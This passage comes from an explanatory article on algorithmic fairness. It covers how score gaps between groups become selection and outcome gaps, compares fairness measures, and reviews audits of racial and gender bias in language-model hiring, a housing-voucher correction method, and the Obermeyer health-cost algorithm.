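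Other recent work supports editing but also shows its drawbacks. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether removing a race-associated direction changes models' recommendations to users. It compared the results with those from random directions, a control the mortgage study lacked. Removal steadily reduced racially associated recommendations in Qwen3-8B and was up to 9.2 times as effective as telling the model to ignore demographics. However, that figure comes from an edit five times as strong as the one that would delete the direction exactly, so the edit went well beyond removing it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the method that reduced race and gender bias most also damaged fluency most. On one task about gender and professions, it made the model's text 70.5% worse on a standard measure of predictability.

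Reducing a model's awareness of race can increase bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it safer and more helpful. After training, the rate of biased answers to explicit questions fell from about 50% to 8%, but in word-association tests the model linked "black" with guilt, weapons and negative words more often. The paper's explanation is that the trained model tends to treat "black" and "white" as colours when a prompt is ambiguous, so it does not apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

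Information that a model encodes but does not express can still matter if other software uses the model's activations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures. When a worker's gender was unclear, some models encoded a florist, nurse or preschool teacher as female but answered "male" when forced to choose. The reverse never occurred, and the asymmetry was present before safety training. A search engine that ranks pictures by comparing their vectors would use the model's encodings rather than its answers, so an audit of the answers would miss any bias in the ranking.

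## From score gaps to gaps in who is selected

A score gap is a difference between groups in the distribution of their scores. A score affects an applicant only when someone uses it to make a decision. Most organisations either select everyone above a cut-off or rank the applicants and fill the places from the top. The average score gap alone does not predict the gap in selection, because the same score gap can produce very different selection gaps depending on how many people the organisation takes.

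### How the cut-off changes the gap

Suppose scores in groups A and B are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's mean is 0.2 lower. A cut-off c standard deviations above group A's mean is c + 0.2 above group B's, so the share of group B selected is 1 − Φ(c + 0.2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Difference | Ratio |
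|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7 points | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.4 points | 0.58 |

As selection gets stricter, the difference between the groups' selection rates shrinks, but their ratio moves further from parity. This happens because a normal curve thins out proportionally faster towards its tail. Raising the cutoff by 0.2 standard deviations excludes about a sixth of the people in the top half, but more than two-fifths of those in the top 1%. The same scores can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule when half of group A is selected and fail it when one in 20 is.

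Something similar happens when almost everyone is accepted. A cut-off that accepts 99% of group A accepts 98.3% of group B. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.99, but members of group B are 1.7 times as likely to be rejected.

Groups can also differ in spread. Suppose groups A and B have the same mean score, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A cut-off at the mean selects half of each group. A cut-off that selects 5% of group A selects only 2% of group B, a more unequal ratio than the mean gap of 0.2 produced. A lenient cut-off favours group B instead, selecting 98% of group B when it selects 95% of group A.

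Scores can be less spread out in one group than in another because the model has less information about that group's members. If its scores are calibrated, it has to score most of them close to the group's average, since it has too little evidence for a very high or very low estimate. Few of them then reach a strict cut-off, even if just as many deserve to as in the other group.

### Measures that cover every cut-off

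One way to avoid depending on a single cut-off is to average the selection gap over all of them. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, this average equals the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores:

W = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt.

Here F_A(t) is the share of group A that scores t or less, and the integral is the area between the groups' cumulative curves. The vertical distance between the curves at t is the selection gap for a cut-off at t. The horizontal distance at a given rank is the difference in score between two people who hold that rank within their own groups. Adding up the vertical distances gives the average selection gap, and adding up the horizontal distances gives the Wasserstein distance. The two are equal because both sums measure the same area. When the area is zero, the groups have equal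 selection rates at every cut-off, and Jiang and colleagues say that the model satisfies "strong demographic parity".

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, call the same quantity the area between cumulative curves and give an example in which two groups have the same mean score, 0.5, but can be selected at very different rates. In the first group, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. Everyone in the second group scores 0.5. A cut-off just below 0.5 selects 20% of the first group and all of the second, while a cut-off just above 0.5 selects 20% of the first and none of the second. The area is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the selection gap averages 16 percentage points across all cut-offs from 0 to 1.

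This can happen in practice when developers train a model to close the gap in means. Using US survey data about employment, Han and colleagues found that penalizing the gap in means between men and women reduced it from 6.7 points to 0.4, but the average selection gap only fell from 7.1 points to 3.3. The training had mostly made gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

The Wasserstein distance gives equal weight to every possible score, including scores that hardly anyone gets. It also changes if someone stretches part of the scale, even when the applicants stay in the same order. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, 2023) point out that a company could use this to hide a gap. They propose a version based on ranks, in which each cut-off is the score of an applicant drawn at random from the whole population. Cut-offs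 in crowded parts of the scale then count for more, and the result depends only on the order of the applicants. They also show how much of the total favours each group, which an average of absolute gaps would hide.

The rank-biserial correlation, another measure based on ranks, compares every member of group A with every member of group B. It is the share of pairs in which the member of A scores higher minus the share in which the member of B does. The table gives these measures for the two normal examples, with groups of equal size.

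| | Means 0.2 apart, equal spread | Equal means, spreads of 1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average selection gap, cut-offs drawn by rank | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Largest selection gap at any cut-off | 8.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.11 | 0 |
| Group B's selection rate when A's is 5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The left-hand case is worse on all five summary measures, but group B fares worse in the right-hand case when an employer takes the top 5%. A measure that covers every cut-off is useful when the cut-off is unknown, but if it is known, it is better to measure the gap there.

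New York City struggled with this choice when writing the rules for Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, including those that produce scores. The first draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, and a revised draft compared the share of each group scoring above the overall median (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, *Local Law 144*). Using the median amounts to assuming that the employer selects half of all candidates.

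Filippi and colleagues checked both tests on scores that a recruitment company's ten models had given to 77,460 candidates. The company's real cut-off was 50 out of 100. They looked at gender and ethnicity for each model, making 20 cases. In three cases, a group fell below four-fifths at the real cut-off but not in the median test, and in another the reverse happened. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off, while their ratio of average scores was 0.89. The ratio of averages is also weak because adding 100 points to everybody's score would bring it close to 1 without changing any decisions.

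### Ten language models and a limited number of places

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common measures of score gaps predict who gets selected when places are limited. They used ten downloadable chat models, from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

In the first task, the models judged whether candidates were a good fit for one of four jobs, such as financial analyst. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write six résumés per job, of high, medium or low quality, and used names to suggest that a candidate was a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic man or woman. A candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No". In the second task, the models graded essays from 1 to 5. The essays were by native English speakers and by learners from ten Asian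 countries and territories. An essay's score was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

Cyberey and colleagues then simulated selection. For jobs, they ran 1,800 rounds, each time drawing a pool of eight candidates, one from each group, and selecting the top one to five scorers. For essays, they ran 1,200 rounds with pools of ten. They compared each group's selection rate with that of white men or native speakers, first among all candidates and then among only the qualified ones, meaning those with high-quality résumés or essays that human raters had placed in the top half.

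The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the resulting selection gaps. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap. An asterisk marks a correlation that was not significant at the 1% level.

| Measure of score gap | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
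| Wasserstein distance | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the gap in means accounted for less than 2% of the variation in selection gaps, and the rank-biserial correlation for about 74%. Most measures did better as the number of places rose to three, but the gap in means never got above 0.19. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the models from fairest to least fair using the three conventional measures, including the gap in means, models with larger selection gaps often ranked ahead of models with smaller ones. All three measures also understated the disadvantage to white women in the résumé task.

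Much of this failure occurs because candidates compete for limited places. Suppose a model gives the same résumé a score of 0.98 under a man's name and 0.97 under a woman's. The gap in mean scores is only 0.01, but if the two compete for one place, the man is selected every time. Many of the points in Cyberey and colleagues' data show almost no gap in means but a sizeable gap in selection.

The shape of the distributions also matters. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but résumé scores bunched near the top, with a long tail of low scores. A few very low scores can lower a group's average a lot, even though those candidates had no chance of selection.

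The success of the rank-biserial correlation is not very surprising. If one member of each group competes for one place, it exactly equals the selection gap, because both are based on who wins each pairing. With eight candidates the two are no longer identical, but they are still closely related and calculated from the same models' scores. The simulations also never selected fewer than one candidate in ten. In a strict selection from a large pool, differences in spread matter more, and the rank-biserial correlation can miss them entirely, as it did in the right-hand column of the earlier table. Cyberey and colleagues are right that a measure should resemble the decision it stands for, but an auditor who can simulate the decision can measure the selection gap directly.

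### What recent audits of hiring found

Most recent audits of language models in hiring examine decisions rather than scores. Gao and colleagues audited 14 models and found that only the oldest favoured white-associated names. Their audit also shows how much the figures behind a gap can vary. The table covers six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white-associated names.

| Model | Said yes | Gap in points (95% interval) | Pairs decided differently |
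|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was similar in size to the 3.2 points that a 2004 experiment found among human employers, but the relative difference in selection was much smaller. The employers called back only about 6.5% of applicants with Black-associated names, so those with white-associated names got 50% more callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo selected nearly everyone, so its selection ratio was about 0.98. The relative gap was larger for rejections, at roughly 10% of applicants with Black-associated names and 8% of those with white-associated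 names.

The last column shows how often the decision changed when only the name did, which the gap does not measure. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap, yet it decided 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs differently when only the name changed. The white-associated name won 871 of these and the Black-associated name 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out. A model with no significant gap can therefore still deny interviews to applicants in both groups because of their names. Gemma-4-31B-it had a significant gap, but its decisions changed with the name far less often.

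Gaps between men and women were sometimes larger. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, favoured women by 5.80 points (5.48 to 6.12), while GPT-5.4-mini favoured men by 0.11 points (−0.14 to 0.35), which was not statistically significant.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found erratic individual results but no significant overall difference, in this case between two sets of surnames in India. One set came from groups that the constitution protects as Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and the other was a comparison set. Four downloadable models scored résumés for 14 jobs under 80 names. GPT-OSS-120B gave two candidates the same score of 85 for a complete résumé. When the researchers removed two qualifications from both, it gave one candidate 55 and the other 78. The candidate with the lower score had a surname from a protected group, but other models produced large gaps in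 the opposite direction.

The same study shows that a gap in scores need not affect decisions. MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a software job an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three extra ones were added, but the model shortlisted every version whenever it had to answer yes or no. Across jobs, the cut-off score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer who switched models and kept the same cut-off would apply a different standard.

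### When the test matters as much as the applicant

Models behave differently when they have to choose between people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models pick one of two people for a promotion, a mortgage or some other benefit. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and 54.1% when only the names revealed gender. The 56.4% figure means that men were chosen 0.77 times as often as women, though a mean score gap of about 0.2 standard deviations would be enough to produce that ratio when comparing a random man with a random woman. When choosing whom to evict or lay off, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time.

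The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. The models chose the first candidate in 57.2% of decisions about benefits. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models instead favored the second candidate, picking the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

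Randomising the order of candidates stops a model's preference for the top of the list from distorting a comparison between groups, but employers may not randomise. If a system lists candidates alphabetically, and surnames differ between ethnic groups, that preference could produce an ethnic gap in selection even if the model ignores ethnicity.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most careful test so far of the effect of format. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

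None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, candidates with Black-associated names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (0.002 to 0.092) but shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often (the interval runs from 0.5 points less to 0.2 more). In the rankings, the average difference was 0.008 of a position (−0.044 to 0.060). Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 of a position (0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, this effect was nearly twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the data are not sufficient to establish which is really larger.

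Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that was not there. With a reworded prompt, Black-associated names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-associated ones, but the schedule for this part of the study had assigned weaker applications to the Black-associated names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the wording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

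Some of the disagreement between audits reflects real differences between models. Gao and colleagues used the same method on models from 2023 and 2024 and found opposite gaps, so two accurate audits could contradict each other because they tested different versions.

The direction of the bias an audit finds can also depend on which decision it tests, such as hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, identical résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but five of the seven tended to offer them lower pay.

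How a prompt reveals the applicant's group also affects the measured gap. Most audits rely on names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* instead stated the candidate's gender or race outright and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Six small models gave women lower scores when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.31. They gave candidates who were not white much lower scores when advertisements asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. These effects are far larger than those in name-based audits, and mostly in the opposite direction. The explicit label seems to be the main cause, but the models had at most eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Karvonen and Marks had already shown that adding realistic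 details about an employer can create gaps that do not appear with a simpler prompt.

Finally, making a model choose between candidates reveals small preferences that ratings can hide. A model that rates two people 4 out of 5 has treated them equally, but if it must pick one, even a slight preference decides who is selected. Allowing ties hides that preference again. Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared a tie in every set of candidates with otherwise identical applications, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. Such ties reveal little about how a model would treat applicants who are similar but not identical.

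### What an auditor should report

An auditor should test the decision the organisation will make, using the same model version, prompt, cut-off or number of places, and a typical pool of applicants. The report should give each group's selection rate, the difference and ratio between the rates, and their uncertainty intervals. If the cut-off may change, a curve of selection rates across the plausible range is more informative than a single average. The housing agency, for example, would recalculate the gap for a year with half as many vouchers.

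For paired tests, the auditor should also report the share of pairs in which changing the name changed the decision, in each direction. If the model compares applicants with each other, the auditor should rotate their order, report how much position affects the decision, and state whether ties were possible. Every group must have the same mix of applications in every part of the study, including any parts added later.

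An audit that finds no bias should also state how large a bias it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting artificial disparities in their triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Disparities are harder to detect when selection is strict. In the example with means 0.2 apart, an auditor comparing separate samples of applicants would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap when half of group A is selected. The auditor would need about 2,000 per group at a 5% selection rate and nearly 7,000 at 1%.

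## From equal decisions to unequal outcomes

Making favourable decisions at the same rate for both groups closes a gap in outcomes only if unequal decisions were its sole cause. If landlords, employers or family circumstances also favour one group, equal decisions can leave the gap in place or create a new one.

### How the gaps combine

Ravishankar and colleagues split an outcome disparity into three quantities. In the voucher example, they are:

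- a, the effect of the decision: how much a voucher raises someone's chance of having a lease
- b, the direct gap: group B's chance of a lease minus group A's, among people who received the same decision
- c, the decision gap: group B's voucher rate minus group A's.

If a voucher helps both groups equally, a group's lease rate is its rate without vouchers plus a times the share of its members who get one. Subtracting group A's lease rate from group B's gives ac + b, so

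outcome disparity = |ac + b|.

Suppose a voucher raises the chance of a lease by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80% in group A, and the agency gives vouchers to 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Then a is 0.6, c is −0.2 and ac is −0.12. For three values of b, the table shows what happens when the agency raises group B's voucher rate to 50%.

| Direct gap, b | Lease rates before (A, B) | Lease rates after (A, B) | Outcome gap |
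|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 38% | 50%, 50% | falls from 12 points to 0 |
| −0.10 | 50%, 28% | 50%, 40% | falls from 22 points to 10 |
| 0.12 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 62% | rises from 0 points to 12 |

In the first row, the agency's decisions caused the whole gap. In the second, landlords also turn away members of group B, whatever the agency does. In the third, members of group B more often have relatives who can rent them a room, which had exactly offset their lower voucher rate.

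To close the gap in the second row, the agency would need a decision gap of −b/a, or about 0.17 in group B's favour. The agency would then give vouchers to 67% of group B and 50% of group A. If b were larger than a in absolute value, no pair of voucher rates could close the gap.

The formula no longer holds if a voucher helps one group more than the other. In the earlier example, landlords accepted 36 of group A's 40 voucher holders and 24 of group B's 40, so a is 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. The gap at equal decisions then grows as more people get vouchers, from 12 points when 40% of each group gets one to 24 points when 80% does.

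Real voucher programmes have this problem, though not everywhere. Nearly 40% of people who receive a US housing voucher fail to lease a home with it, and the success rate is lower for Black and Hispanic renters, according to Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak (2024) in *Housing Voucher Lease-Up Rates*. *Increasing Residential Opportunity for Housing Choice Voucher Holders* notes that the difference also appears within the same housing markets, so differences between cities don't fully explain it. But Khadduri, Walton and Solari (2021), in *How Well Do Housing Vouchers Work for Black Families Experiencing Homelessness?*, found similarly high success rates for Black and white families who had priority access to vouchers after staying in emergency shelters. The national success rate also fell from 66% in 2018 to 57% in 2022, according to a study summarised by the housing advocacy group NLIHC, so an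 agency that measured these quantities once could not assume that they would stay the same.

### A network with an extra node

Ravishankar and colleagues wanted to find a small, easily described change to an official's decisions that would close the outcome gap. They compared the observed decision-maker, who made the decisions in the records, with a desired one, whose decisions would lead to equal outcomes. They assumed that the two differ only in how they represent the same information about an applicant, and called this difference "representational disparity".

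The model is a small neural network that takes group membership S and the applicant's other data X as inputs. A hidden layer turns these into a few numbers, and the network uses them to compute the probability of a favourable decision. The observed decision-maker uses only some of the hidden nodes, while the desired one uses those and at least one extra node. The representational disparity is whatever any extra nodes add to the calculation. A final part of the network predicts the outcome from S, X and the decision.

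Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

1. the outcome gap between the groups under the desired decisions
2. the total size of the weights attached to the extra node, ignoring their signs
3. the error in predicting the decisions officials actually made
4. the error in predicting the outcomes.

In the main experiments, these four quantities had weights of 0.99, 0.01, 1,000 and 1,000. The large weights on the last two make the network fit the records closely before it corrects anything. The second quantity pushes unnecessary network weights to zero, so that the correction stays small and depends on few inputs. Without it, the network could close the gap with a rule too complicated for any official to follow.

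### The first theorem

The first theorem gives the exact correction for a simple case where the decision depends only on group membership, the outcome depends only on the decision, there is one extra node, and closing the outcome gap matters far more than keeping the weights small.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of approval. Suppose officials approve 30% of group B, coded S = 1, and 50% of group A, coded S = 0. The log-odds are −0.847 and 0, so the gap, δ, is −0.847. The extra node adds

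w × max(0, u × S + k)

to an applicant's log-odds, where u is the weight going into the node, w is the weight coming out, and k is a constant.

If k is 0, the node adds nothing for group A and w × u for group B, so the gap closes when w × u = 0.847. Many pairs of weights have this product, such as 0.5 and 1.69, which sum to 2.19. The sum is smallest, at 1.84, when both weights are √0.847, or about 0.92. Group B's log-odds then rise from −0.847 to 0, which raises its approval rate from 30% to 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that training reaches this solution if the weights start with suitable signs and sizes.

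However, the arbitrary choice of which group to code as 1 determines who gains or loses. If the analyst chooses group A instead, δ becomes +0.847 and the best weights are −0.92 and 0.92. The correction then lowers group A's approval rate to 30% and leaves group B's unchanged. Outcomes are equal and the penalty on the weights is the same under either coding, but under this one a fifth of group A loses approval.

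The second theorem allows other data about applicants and several extra nodes. The best solution still uses only one node and ignores the other data, provided that these data are unrelated to group membership and the gap in log-odds is the same for every kind of applicant. The theorem does not show that training will find this solution.

The third theorem covers the case where keeping weights small matters about as much as equalizing outcomes. The best correction may then close only part of the gap, and it may push both groups towards the same extreme. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with invented data in which officials approved 1% of one group and 60% of the other. Training from one set of starting weights cut the outcome gap from 0.59 to 0.05, mainly by lowering the higher rate. Training from a second set cut it to 0.03 by making the model approve almost everyone, and training from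 a third changed almost nothing. They recommend training several times and keeping the best result.

### Five cases on three datasets

The main experiments used German Credit (1,000 bank customers, divided by age), Adult (45,222 people in US census data, divided by gender) and Heritage Health (184,308 patient records, divided at age 65). None of these datasets includes both a decision and a later outcome. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore treated the recorded label, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, as the human decision, and generated each person's outcome at random. A favourable decision raised the chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points in the first four cases.

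The cases differ in the direct gap, b. In Case I, b adds to the gap caused by decisions. It offsets half of that gap in Case II and all of it in Case III. In Case IV, b is one and a half times as large as that gap and in the opposite direction, so the outcome gap reverses. In Case V, there is no direct gap, and the outcome is the decision itself.

The table shows the outcome disparity that remained on test data, averaged over ten splits of the data. Each cell gives the figure for the new method first, then the figure for the method of Zemel and colleagues, which is designed only to make decisions independent of group.

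| Case | German Credit | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: direct gap adds | 0.0187, 0.0614 | 0.0698, 0.1199 | 0.0012, 0.0544 |
| II: offsets half | 0.0165, 0.0247 | 0.0053, 0.0518 | 0.0024, 0.0253 |
| III: offsets all | 0.0171, 0.0554 | 0.0035, 0.1114 | 0.0013, 0.0520 |
| IV: reverses the gap | 0.0217, 0.0786 | 0.0050, 0.1669 | 0.0031, 0.0781 |
| V: no direct gap | 0.0244, 0.0148 | 0.0053, 0.0124 | 0.0031, 0.0022 |

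Case III shows most clearly how equalizing decisions can make outcomes unequal. On the Adult dataset, the decision gap contributes −0.117 to the outcome gap and the direct gap contributes +0.117, so the two cancel and outcomes start out equal. The new method learned weights close to zero and left the decisions unchanged. Zemel and colleagues' method removed the decision gap, which left nothing to offset the direct gap and produced an outcome disparity of 0.1114.

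In Case I on Adult, the new method left a disparity of 0.0698. Ravishankar and colleagues say that changing decisions alone could not have removed all of it, but their own formula does not support this. With a of 0.6 and b of −0.1 (they reduced b slightly to keep men's chance of a good outcome at or below 100%), the gap would close if women's rate of favourable decisions were 17 points higher than men's, for example at about 48% for women and 31% for men. A more likely explanation is that training narrowed the gap by lowering men's rate instead of raising women's. Cutting men's rate to about 6% and leaving women's at 11% would leave a disparity of 0.07.

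On Adult in Case V, training lowered men's chances of a favourable decision by about 20 points on average in nine of the ten splits and hardly changed women's. On German Credit, it raised the lower group's chances in five splits and lowered the higher group's in the other five. Raising one group's chances and lowering the other's are very different policies for a bank or a housing agency, but none of the four objectives favours either.

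The new method does make more consistent corrections, which an official could follow as advice more easily. It tends to shift everyone in a group in the same direction by a similar amount, whereas Zemel and colleagues' method raises many people's chances and lowers many others' within the same group. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The paper describes accuracy as the share of cases in which the desired decision matches the observed one, but on Adult it is 0.77 in Case V, where the method changed many decisions, and only 0.59 in Case III, where it changed almost none.

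### What the extra node describes

The three theorems do not cover the cases in which the new method does best. They assume that the outcome does not depend on group once the decision is known, which makes b zero. Only Case V satisfies this assumption, and equal decisions are enough there, so Zemel and colleagues' method does about as well. In Cases I to IV, the evidence for the new method comes from experiments in which the researchers chose b and generated outcomes to match. The comparison is also rather one-sided, since only the new method uses information about outcomes. It shows that a method needs this information when b is not zero, but not how well the new method would estimate b from a real agency's records.

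The extra node is also a doubtful indicator of what an official perceives. Suppose one official distrusts documents from group B, while another believes them but obeys an instruction to keep group B's approvals low. The network learns only from their decisions, so if both approve 30% of group B and 50% of group A, it learns the same weights of 0.92 for each.

With a direct gap, the node can even indicate a disparity in the wrong person. If an official approves half of each group and sees every case accurately, but landlords create a direct gap of −0.10, closing the outcome gap requires approving 67% of group B, which takes weights of about 0.83. The official would then appear to have a representational disparity because of what landlords do. The opposite happens in Case III, where an official may treat the groups very differently but the node stays at zero because something else offsets the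 effect on outcomes.

On Adult, being a husband had the largest weight. This makes sense statistically, since 45% of husbands in the data had high incomes, compared with 9% of other men, a rate close to that of women. In one split, being a husband contributed −0.70 to the log-odds, roughly halving the odds of a favourable decision. This shrinks a gender gap efficiently, but it seems unlikely to identify something decision-makers had misperceived about husbands. The node is best read as a proposed correction, and a user would still have to judge whether it is reasonable.

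### Equal places in job training

A simulation in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) supports the argument that equal decisions can preserve unequal outcomes. It used data on people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. In the test group of 32,148 people, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men stayed unemployed long term, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

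They estimated how much each of six programmes would help each person, then simulated giving places first to those with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Vocational and computer courses lowered that risk by about 11 points on average. The table shows the results when everyone who gets a place goes to the most effective programme still available. "Equal opportunity" scores are adjusted so that, among people who will stay unemployed, the model identifies similar shares of women and men.

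| Places | Scores | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | Unadjusted | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Actual number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | Unadjusted | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The unadjusted scores were higher for women, so more women got places on effective courses. The adjustment brought women's predicted risk closer to men's, so roughly equal numbers of places went to women and men, and the original gap mostly remained. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have preferred the adjusted version.

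This depends on the score being used to give help. Some proposals would instead withhold training from people at the highest risk, on the grounds that it would be wasted on them, and a higher score would then count against women. A version of that policy did not improve efficiency in the simulation.

The estimated programme effects are reliable only if the records contain every important factor that influenced both who got a place and who found work. The results for five times as many places also assume that the courses would remain equally effective, which may be optimistic because some graduates might take jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

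### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Decisions can also look equal because the score measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is from the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

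The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients at the middle of the risk range, care that year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Calibration on illness was much worse. At the 97th percentile of risk, where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and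 discrimination by doctors.

The disadvantage to Black patients was visible only after accounting for how ill people were. Comparing scores or decisions alone would not have revealed it. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average than white patients (52nd percentile versus 50th), and they made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically but only 11.9% of the sample.

A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase overstates what a better target would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and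 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The study did not measure how much the programme improved anyone's health, so it cannot show how large an outcome disparity the software caused.

### How people use scores

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions in that programme and could have corrected the scores, but they barely did. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

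In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Black and white homeless people received similar risk scores but were helped at different rates. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied the county's switch from an interview, which tended to give white clients higher risk scores, to a model based on public records. Under the new model, Black clients averaged 7.1 out of 10 and white clients 6.6. But housing providers enrolled 19.5% of Black clients and 23.3% of white clients, a gap about as large as before the switch.

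Most of the remaining gap was among people who also completed a short survey. Staff had to give the survey when a client's records were too sparse for the model, which was more often the case for white clients. They could also give it in other cases. The higher of the two scores counted, so the survey could raise a client's priority but not lower it. Staff surveyed 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. Among those surveyed, providers enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients.

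The difference in enrolment is not clear evidence that staff were biased. White clients were more likely to be chronically homeless, which affects eligibility, and only 399 people took the survey. Among those surveyed, Black clients' odds of enrolment were still about half those of white clients after adjustment for eligibility and other factors, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. One of the researchers also led the development of the model. Enrolment with a provider is a decision made before the client has a home, so it doesn't show who was eventually housed.

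The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that bail judges rejected 54% of an algorithm's recommendations to detain a defendant and 12% of its recommendations to release one. Nine in ten judges who could overrule the algorithm performed worse than it did.

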